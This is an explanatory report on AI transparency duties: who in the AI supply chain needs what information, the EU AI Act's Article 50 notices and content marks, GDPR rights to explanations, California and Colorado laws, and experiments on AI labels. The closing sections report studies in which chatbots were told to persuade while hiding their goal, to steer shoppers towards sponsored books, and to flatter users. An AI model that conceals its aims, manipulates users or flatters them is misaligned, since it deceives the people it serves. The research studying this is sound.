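# Transparency requirements for AI systems: what users, developers and customers must be told, and what disclosure can achieve

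## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent, and to whom?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means telling people what they need to know about an AI system: that someone is using it, how it arrives at its outputs, how its makers built and tested it, and what can go wrong. Giving people this information is called disclosure, whether it is required by law or voluntary. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, trace the use of disclosure as a regulatory tool in the United States back to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. They note that governments turn to it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

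Official definitions of AI transparency are broad. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), defines it as stakeholders receiving relevant information about a system. Under *Recital 27* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, transparency covers traceability and explainability, telling people when they are dealing with an AI, informing the organisations that use a system about its capabilities and limits, and informing the people it affects about their rights. Recitals explain a law's purposes and do not themselves create duties.

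What counts as "relevant" in the ISO/IEC definition depends on the audience, since information that helps an engineer may be useless to someone whose bank has just refused her a loan. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) therefore builds the audience into its definition. It defines a system as transparent to a person in a given role to the degree that the system's structure can settle the questions that person has a legitimate reason to ask. Those questions come from the person's rights and responsibilities. Someone with a right to correct errors, for example, needs to be able to see them.

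### The chain from model developer to loan applicant

A bank might use an AI assistant to handle loan applications. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, first trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. A software company then builds the loan assistant on that model. The software company is a downstream developer, a term that *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses for anyone who modifies another actor's model through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), scaffolding (software wrapped around the model) or other techniques. The bank buys the assistant and is the business customer. Under EU law, the bank is a "deployer", and a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name is a "provider".

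A loan officer who asks the assistant for a recommendation is an end user, and so is an applicant who chats with it on the bank's website. An applicant who fills in a paper form at a branch and never uses the assistant is an affected person, because it helps to decide her case. Regulators and the general public are outside the chain but have their own questions.

| Party | In the loan example | What they would want to know |
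|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | What others build on the model, and which failures or misuse appear after release |
| Downstream developer | The software company | What the model does badly, how to adapt it, what went into its training, when it will change |
| Business customer | The bank | Whether the assistant suits its borrowers, how often it errs and for whom, which legal duties the bank takes on |
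| End user | The loan officer; the applicant in the chat | Whether this answer is right, what it rests on, where personal data goes |
| Affected person | The applicant with the paper form | That an AI played a part, why the bank refused, how to correct a mistake or challenge the decision |
| Regulator | A financial or data protection authority | Whether the system complies with the law, and whether evidence supports the companies' claims |
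| Public | Everyone else, including people whose data trained the model | Whose data the companies used, whether lending is fair, what dangers the model poses |

Lenders already use other companies' AI. The US mortgage lender Pennymac, for example, uses generative AI tools from Amazon Web Services, according to Computer Weekly's *US mortgage provider moves beyond ‘superficial AI integrations’* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers the fourth survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third-party AI accounted for 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances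 about safety, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and they were describing themselves. But banking is closely supervised, so business customers in other industries probably don't know much more.

The parties' interests can also conflict. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) considered what each person involved in a loan application would want from the system, as one of six scenarios. The applicant would like to know what she could do differently to lower her risk score. The lender may fear that applicants who understand the scoring too well will game it. Tomsett and colleagues also give a separate role to past borrowers whose records trained the system. These people may not know that their data was used, and if they ask the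 lender to delete it, the system may behave exactly as before until someone retrains it.

The parties in the chain hold different information, just as they have different questions. The model developer knows how it trained the model, the software company knows what instructions it added, and only the bank knows its lending policy and what the loan officer did with the recommendation. An applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?", involves all of these. Brännström and colleagues make the same point about a rejected job candidate, drawing on a real case in which a municipality assessed an AI recruitment tool before adopting it. The candidate's question is about the whole hiring process, including the acceptance criteria and the competing candidates, so an accuracy or fairness score for the model alone cannot answer it.

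EU law divides the duty to inform between the developers of AI systems and the deployers who use them. Under the AI Act's *Recital 72*, developers of high-risk systems should design them so that deployers can understand how they work. Under *Recital 93*, deployers have a critical role in informing the people about whom they make decisions, because they know best how they will use the system and on whom. Systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness are high-risk unless their purpose is to detect fraud, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope explains. A bank's duties as a deployer of such a system were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explained in July 2026 in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

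### Notice, explanation, documentation and access

An organisation can be open in one way and closed in another, so it helps to separate four forms of transparency.

Notice means telling people that AI is in use. The bank might put an AI label on its chat window to tell the applicant that they are dealing with an AI. (The term "AI label" also covers notices that an AI made a piece of content.) Notice is easy to give, and people can hardly ask about an assistant they do not know exists. But notice does not show whether the assistant is any good.

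An explanation gives the reasons for a particular output, and different people need different explanations. In the lending example in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), the loan officer wants to check whether the model's recommendation for a given applicant is justified. If the training data includes earlier officers' written reasons, the system can explain its recommendation in the same terms. The rejected applicant wants an explanation based on his own profile. Brännström and colleagues stress that when software generates an explanation after the fact, and the underlying system lacks the information needed to settle the question, the result is an approximation at best and misleading at worst.

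Documentation describes a system's purpose and how a company built and tested it. Common examples are the model card, which covers a model's intended use, test results and limits, and the system card, a longer report on a released system that includes its safety tests and safeguards. Documentation does not explain individual decisions, such as why a bank refused an applicant. It matters most to people who build or buy AI systems, and they often find it inadequate. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) catalogues 115 difficulties with information and documentation among developers who reuse other people's models. Of these, 61 were requests for guidance on how to do something, such as making a function work with the developer's own custom model.

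Access lets outsiders examine a system and its records themselves. A regulator might read the software company's internal test records, or an auditor might run new tests on the assistant. (An audit is an examination against a stated standard by someone outside the team responsible.) Notice, explanation and documentation are what an organisation chooses or is required to say about itself, and only access lets outsiders check those statements. The ISO/IEC taxonomy has a separate heading for access to a system's internal elements, but the definition in Recital 27 does not mention outside inspection.

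Few people can use access directly, which is one reason some standards set different targets for different audiences. The engineering association IEEE published one such standard for autonomous systems in 2021. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the standard's five levels of transparency, from minimal to stringent, for each of five groups: users, certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings, and the broader public. A manufacturer could meet the strictest level for accident investigators and only the lowest for users.

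### How disclosure is supposed to work

Publishing information does not by itself change anything for a loan applicant. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere, among them nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate financial reports. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. From this work came what the three call the "action cycle", a sequence of providing information, using it and responding to it. Spelled out for the bank, the cycle has five steps:

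1. The bank publishes the information. It may be partial or out of date, for instance if the test results describe an earlier version of the assistant.
2. The applicant finds it. She will not if it sits deep in the terms and conditions.
3. She understands it. A list of statistical weights would defeat most people.
4. She acts on it, by correcting an error in her file, complaining, or applying to another lender.
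5. The bank notices and responds in the way the policy's authors intended, for example by fixing the data or pressing the software company for a better product.

Disclosure fails if any step fails, and partial failures compound. Suppose that half of 1,000 refused applicants find the notice, half of those understand it, and half of those act on it. The bank then hears from 125 people. Better-informed parties can also find it hard to act. A bank that dislikes what it learns about a supplier needs an alternative, but in the British survey three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网.

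Weil and colleagues describe two ways disclosure can work despite a weak link. Third parties such as consumer groups can translate complicated information or act on it politically, although their agenda may differ from that of the people they speak for. Companies also sometimes act before they face pressure, as some chemical firms did when they had to disclose toxic pollution and cut it before the press and public had reacted. Weil and colleagues would look for tools other than disclosure where no agreed measure exists, where nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or where the responsible agency cannot oversee the system.

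### What users, builders and policymakers say they get

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, compared what different groups want to know about generative AI with what information they believe is available. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they surveyed 400 people: 250 end users, 94 builders (technical developers and product staff who put generative AI into products) and 56 policymakers (people who work in or advise on AI regulation). They recruited 290 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and 110 through their professional networks. Builders came mainly through Prolific according to the main text, but mainly through networks according to the appendix. The appendix also lists four "other" respondents, which would bring the total to 404. Over two thirds of the sample lived in the United States or South Africa, and none of the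 three groups was randomly sampled.

The survey covered 13 features. Six are things a user might meet while using a tool: AI labels, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, statements of what the tool should not do, source citations, and system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything). The other seven concern governance: training data information, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy policies, and recourse, meaning a way to report or challenge a bad result. Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also said whether a generative AI tool that they had used recently or used regularly offered it, with "yes", "no" or "unsure" as the options. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the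 percentage who answered "yes" among those who gave a definite answer:

gap = importance (0–100) − availability (% "yes" out of "yes" and "no")

Among end users, for instance, availability of privacy information was 66% and the gap was 25, which implies an importance of about 91.

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
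| Mean gap, according to the main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Mean gap, according to a figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Mean importance | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Mean availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The paper does not explain why its two sets of mean gaps differ, but the ranking is the same in both. The three groups rate importance almost identically, so nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from what they think is available.

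The order of the gaps is more reliable than their size. The formula subtracts a share of people from an average rating, so a gap of 35 is not 35% of anything, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the magnitudes are uncertain. Their exclusion of "don't know" answers matters more, because those answers were unevenly spread. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available and 112 could not say whether training data information was, against 10 to 35 for the user-facing features. With 121 people unsure, an availability of 50% among the rest would drop to about 35% if "don't know" counted as "no". Counting it that way is defensible, because someone who doesn't know whether an audit exists gets little out of it. The published gaps for governance features may therefore be too small.

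Perceived availability also differs from actual availability. A builder and an end user of the same chatbot may disagree about whether documentation is available, even though the same documents are online for both. The figures on model cards suggest that this happens a lot, and that the action cycle often stops because people don't find the information. Comprehension seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for those who do find it. End users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, against 80 for builders, though these end users are probably more technical than most. Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of power, since builders have the most influence over what companies disclose and in what form. They cite Ananny and Crawford, who argue that disclosure can overwhelm people without shifting power. The pattern could also arise because builders know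 where to look, and a single survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns in all three groups. A third of policymakers prioritised knowing whether an output came from an AI, but only 13 to 15% of end users and builders did. Smith and colleagues use this to criticise laws that concentrate on notice, such as Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 942. The criticism is only partly fair. Labels are most useful to people who don't know that something came from an AI, but the question was about what matters "when you use generative AI tools", and a person who has opened a chatbot already knows what it is.

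Needs also shifted with the task. When end users asked a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, 12% put a statement of the tool's limits among the three features they would find most useful, compared with 44% when they asked about a headache that had lasted four hours. When builders had to choose a model for a product, the share with at least one governance feature in their top three rose from 56% to 77%.

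The survey had no group for affected persons. It counted respondents as end users only if they used generative AI, which leaves out the applicant with the paper form. She has no chat window where she could ask for a source or a confidence score, and no reason to look for a model card, so what she learns about the assistant depends on what the bank tells her.

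## What must people be told when they use AI or are judged by it?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of a bank's AI assistant to make sure that applicants who chat with it know they are dealing with an AI. This rule does not help applicants who fill in a paper form. Their rights come from data protection law and from the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, most of which start in December 2027. In the United States, applicants' rights depend largely on the state they live in.

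### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 imposes four duties, two on providers and two on deployers. They apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The interaction is obviously with an AI |
| Mark AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the original |
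| Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them | Deployer | None outside law enforcement |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four have exceptions for detecting or investigating crime. The information must be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings and accessible to people with disabilities, and people must receive it by their first interaction or exposure.

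The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, give three purposes for the notice of interaction: to let people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, to prevent overreliance, and to help people calibrate their trust, so that they trust a system about as much as its reliability warrants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

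A notice alone does not show how reliable a system is, so it can improve the applicant's judgement only through what she already believes about AI. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it brings her trust closer to the system's actual reliability. Article 50 also has aims that do not depend on changing anyone's judgement. The European Commission mentions personal autonomy and human dignity, and someone might reasonably want to know that she is confiding in a machine even if knowing would not change what she typed.

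### When a chatbot or agent must identify itself

The duty to give notice of interaction applies only if a system passes a four-part test:

1. It is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply is not.
2. Its maker intends it to interact, meaning that people can give it input and it can respond in context. A spam filter or a face-recognition gate does not do this.
3. The interaction is direct. If an employee uses AI to help her write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee.
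4. The interaction is with a natural person, so exchanges purely between machines do not count.

The bank's chat window meets all four parts. An email that the assistant drafts and the loan officer properly reviews and sends needs no notice. But the bank cannot avoid the duty just because an employee could have stepped in, because the European Commission requires actual review, with a human as the applicant's main contact.

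A system that passes the test still needs no notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that she is dealing with an AI. The provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, then consider whether an average member of that audience would recognise it as AI, which should be almost beyond doubt. Coding assistants sold only to professional developers qualify for this exception, as do internal assistants for trained staff, so the loan officer may not need a notice. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not qualify, nor does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

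The exception is narrow because the audience for a public chatbot includes children, elderly people and others who may not recognise an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough for it to apply. This sensibly protects people who would otherwise be fooled, but it also means many people will see notices about something they already know. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

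Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. A greeting that identifies the chatbot as an AI would be enough, as would a prominent banner. A sentence in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a general statement that a website uses AI is insufficient on its own, and calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous. On the telephone, the system needs to say aloud that it is an AI, since a distinctive tone is not enough by itself.

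One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, conversations with children, financial and health advice, and complaints handling. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests they are confused about this.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, have to disclose more. An agent must identify itself as an AI and name the person it is acting for. If a customer's agent phones the bank about a loan, it should tell the bank employee both facts. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, so they should design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation, the agent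 should also remind its own user that it is an AI.

It is useful to name the person behind an agent, because the bank employee needs to know who will be bound by the conversation. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The rules about naming that person and giving periodic reminders come from the guidelines, and a company could challenge either in court.

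### Marks and labels on content

A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file that software can detect, such as a watermark or a piece of metadata. Providers of generative systems must add such marks and also make a means of detection available. The technical solution must meet four requirements as far as is technically feasible:

- **Effective:** it lets people distinguish the system's output from other content.
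- **Reliable:** it identifies that output accurately under normal conditions.
- **Robust:** it still works after common alterations or deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** it works across different companies' systems.

Providers do not have to mark source code, very short outputs such as single words, or material that AI has only lightly edited. The European Commission treats spellchecking, transcription and translation as light editing, but a summary needs a mark because it changes the text more. A narrow exemption also covers technical output that stays within a business.

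These marks mainly help platforms, journalists, researchers and others who check content. Readers cannot see them without a detection tool, so deployers must add a visible or audible label to deepfakes rather than rely on the provider's hidden mark.

The AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, audio recording or video made or altered by AI that closely resembles an existing person, place, event or other thing and that people could wrongly take for genuine. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented customer praising a product can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The deployer's intentions don't affect whether something counts as a deepfake. Deepfakes in films, satire and similar works must still be labelled, but in a way that does not spoil the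 work.

Article 50 leaves a large gap because people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers and so have no duty to label deepfakes. The European Commission gives the example of an individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The provider must still have marked the file, so a platform may be able to detect it, but the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and prominent labels are one of the measures they may use. An individual's deepfake may therefore reach viewers without the label that a company would have to put on one in an advertisement.

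A deployer must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which includes politics, health, consumer safety and the environment. For example, a weather service must label an AI-written storm warning on its social media page. The rule does not cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

Even public-interest text needs no label if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts, not just correct the grammar. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The public should be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility.

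A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers, as long as an editor has checked it. This makes sense if the main danger is unchecked falsehood, because readers have someone to hold responsible, but less sense if the aim is to help readers decide how much to trust AI, since they will not know that AI wrote the article. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell a careful review from a quick glance.

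The duty concerning emotion recognition and biometric categorisation covers systems that use biometric data, such as people's faces or voices, to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into groups. A museum that uses cameras to estimate visitors' ages could put a notice at each entrance. The notice does not have to explain why the museum estimates ages, although data protection law may require that separately. Giving notice does not make a system lawful. For example, the AI Act prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

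A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, published on 10 June 2026, lets companies show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have judged it adequate, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate and may receive more requests for information. The code does not cover the notices telling people that they are interacting with AI or are subject to emotion recognition.

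### Dates, supervisors and fines

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In its recitals, they cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page gives the amended dates for high-risk systems, which appear below with those for Article 50.

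| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including for systems already on the market, except as in the next row |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) |

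The extra four months for older systems applied only to marking. A chatbot launched in 2025 had to identify itself as AI from 2 August 2026, even if its provider had until December to mark its output. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes made before 2 August. But if they publish an older AI-generated text on a matter of public interest after that date, they must label it unless it meets the human-review exemption.

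Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Large maximum fines will not deter many companies in countries where no authority is ready to impose them. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number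 had notified the Commission of their official contact points when the Omnibus was published almost a year later. It names eight countries, not including France, and three of the eight were still awaiting final national decisions.

### What a person judged by an AI can demand

The most useful EU law for the applicant with the paper form is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell the people affected, who can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

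The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have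 changed the result might be enough. The loan applicant, for example, might learn that the bank would have accepted her with a higher income or without a particular missed payment.

This is close to what Tomsett and colleagues imagined a loan applicant would want, and it raises the lender's worry that people will game the score. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court requires it to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The company therefore cannot refuse simply by calling its method secret, but the applicant may have to wait for a decision.

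The GDPR right is weaker when a human makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant could use that reasoning if the loan officer nearly always follows the assistant's recommendation, but her claim is much less certain if the officer actually weighs the recommendation against other evidence.

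The AI Act should fill part of this gap. Deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will have to tell people when such a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The applicant with the paper form would then learn, without having to ask, that an AI played a part. She could also use the right to an explanation, set out on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page, to ask the bank to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That right covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so a human's involvement does not rule it out. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

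It is unclear when the right to an explanation starts. Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A court might hold that nobody can use the right before then. The duty to inform people about high-risk decisions clearly starts on the later date.

### State laws in the United States

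California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, is mainly about content. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, changed it substantially. The original act covered only generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Systems that primarily serve as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

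These companies must, where technically feasible, put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio that their systems create or substantially alter. Each disclosure identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and it must be extremely difficult to remove. Each company must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether content came from its system. These rules do not cover text.

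SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. California now relies on people or platforms to check content for hidden marks, and a viewer who suspects nothing has no reason to check. The EU also requires hidden marks, but it requires visible labels as well for the content most likely to deceive.

New rules apply to companies that license a system to others. If a provider knows that a licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report what it did. If the licensee fails, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. But Morrison Foerster note that providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, so a provider that does not look for violations may never have to act.

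California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not to those used only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is not one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The EU guidelines call for reminders in similar situations but set no interval.

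In September 2026 California added further protections for minors who use companion chatbots. The new law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another new law, SB 947, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

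Colorado has the broadest state law on automated decisions. The legislature passed the first version, SB 24-205, in 2024 and later postponed it to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced that law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or housing. Companies must give notice that they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

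The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades required lenders in every state to give refused applicants specific reasons for the decision, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. This duty applies whether or not the lender used AI, so an applicant may learn why she was refused without learning that AI was involved.

Federal law could override the state rules, a step known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for legislation to pre-empt them. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. The conflict was still unresolved in September 2026. While California's governor was considering the new bills,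 AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

### Labelling in China and South Korea

China puts more responsibility on platforms than the EU does. Its labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require hidden metadata in AI-generated content and visible or audible labels where the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for metadata and tell viewers when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. These duties help address unlabelled deepfakes posted by private individuals, but they also give platforms and the state more control over what people post. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, to label generated output, and to disclose deepfakes clearly. The maximum fine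 is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), compared with €15 million in the EU, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

### One chatbot in Paris and Los Angeles

Suppose an online shop uses the same customer-service chatbot in both cities. A software company launched the chatbot under the company's own name in May 2026. It answers questions, handles complaints and can approve or refuse payment by instalments. On phone calls, it also infers from callers' voices whether they are angry.

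| Situation | Paris | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opens the chat | The chatbot must identify itself as an AI | No general duty to disclose, but California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive customers about its identity in order to make a sale |
| A complaint turns into a long conversation | The Commission's guidelines call for periodic reminders | SB 243 does not apply to a chatbot used only for customer service |
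| The chatbot writes a reply | The text needs a machine-readable mark, since 2 December 2026 for this older system | No mark, because the AI Transparency Act does not cover text |
| It generates a realistic product picture | The picture needs a hidden mark, and a visible label from the shop if it could mislead customers about the product | The picture needs a hidden disclosure, and the system's producer must offer a free verification tool |
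| It analyses a caller's voice for anger | The shop must tell the caller | None of the California laws described above requires a notice |
| It refuses payment by instalments | If the decision is fully automated and significantly affects the customer, she can demand an explanation under the GDPR | Federal credit law entitles her to specific reasons |

In Paris, the software company is responsible for the chat notice and the hidden marks because it is the provider. If the shop had commissioned the chatbot and run it under its own brand, the shop would have those duties. A greeting such as "Hi, I'm Léa, your assistant" would not be enough notice in either case. In Los Angeles, the same greeting could be lawful if the shop was not using it to trick customers into buying something.

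## Does an AI label change what people believe or do?

Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to make almost no difference to how much it can persuade them. The most direct test is in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the last week of July 2026, days before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence to win support for a particular position, and not to reveal this goal. All participants knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. They rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

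| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Only the chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| AI label and purpose | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for and its instructions, including the one to hide its goal; the banner also mentioned the attempt to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

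An ordinary statistical test can fail to find a difference simply because a study is too small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat the label as practically equivalent to no label if it changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) in either direction. The data ruled out a larger effect in both directions. They estimated the difference at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +2. An effect of a point or so is still possible and could matter in a close referendum, but it would do little to protect any one person.

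The label probably had so little effect because it told participants nothing new. In all three groups, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Participants did notice the label, since 97.8% of the AI label group recalled it correctly.

Everyone knew that a campaign was involved, but the chatbot's purpose was new to the people who saw the purpose card. They argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The card's estimated effect on persuasion was negative for all 60 issues.

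The card stated the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instruction to hide that goal, so it is unclear which part made the difference. The instruction to hide the goal might make anyone suspicious, and few campaigns would write such a frank card about themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a purpose disclosure depends on the honesty of the organisation that writes it, and argue for making such disclosures binding and auditable. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a template, since these already require advertisements to name their sponsors.

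Making people harder to persuade also does not necessarily improve their judgement. The chatbot argued from evidence, and the experiment did not measure whether people who resisted it ended up with more accurate views. A health ministry using a chatbot to correct vaccine myths would presumably also persuade fewer people if it showed them such a card.

Disclosure may also need to come before people make up their minds. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two shopping experiments with 2,012 participants, in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored books. When the researchers later revealed the chatbot's intent, the share of people who kept their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points. One group had received an advance warning and seen "Sponsored" labels beside the promoted books, but participants found the later explanation more informative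 than the labels.

### Warnings about flattery

Even a specific warning does not always help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

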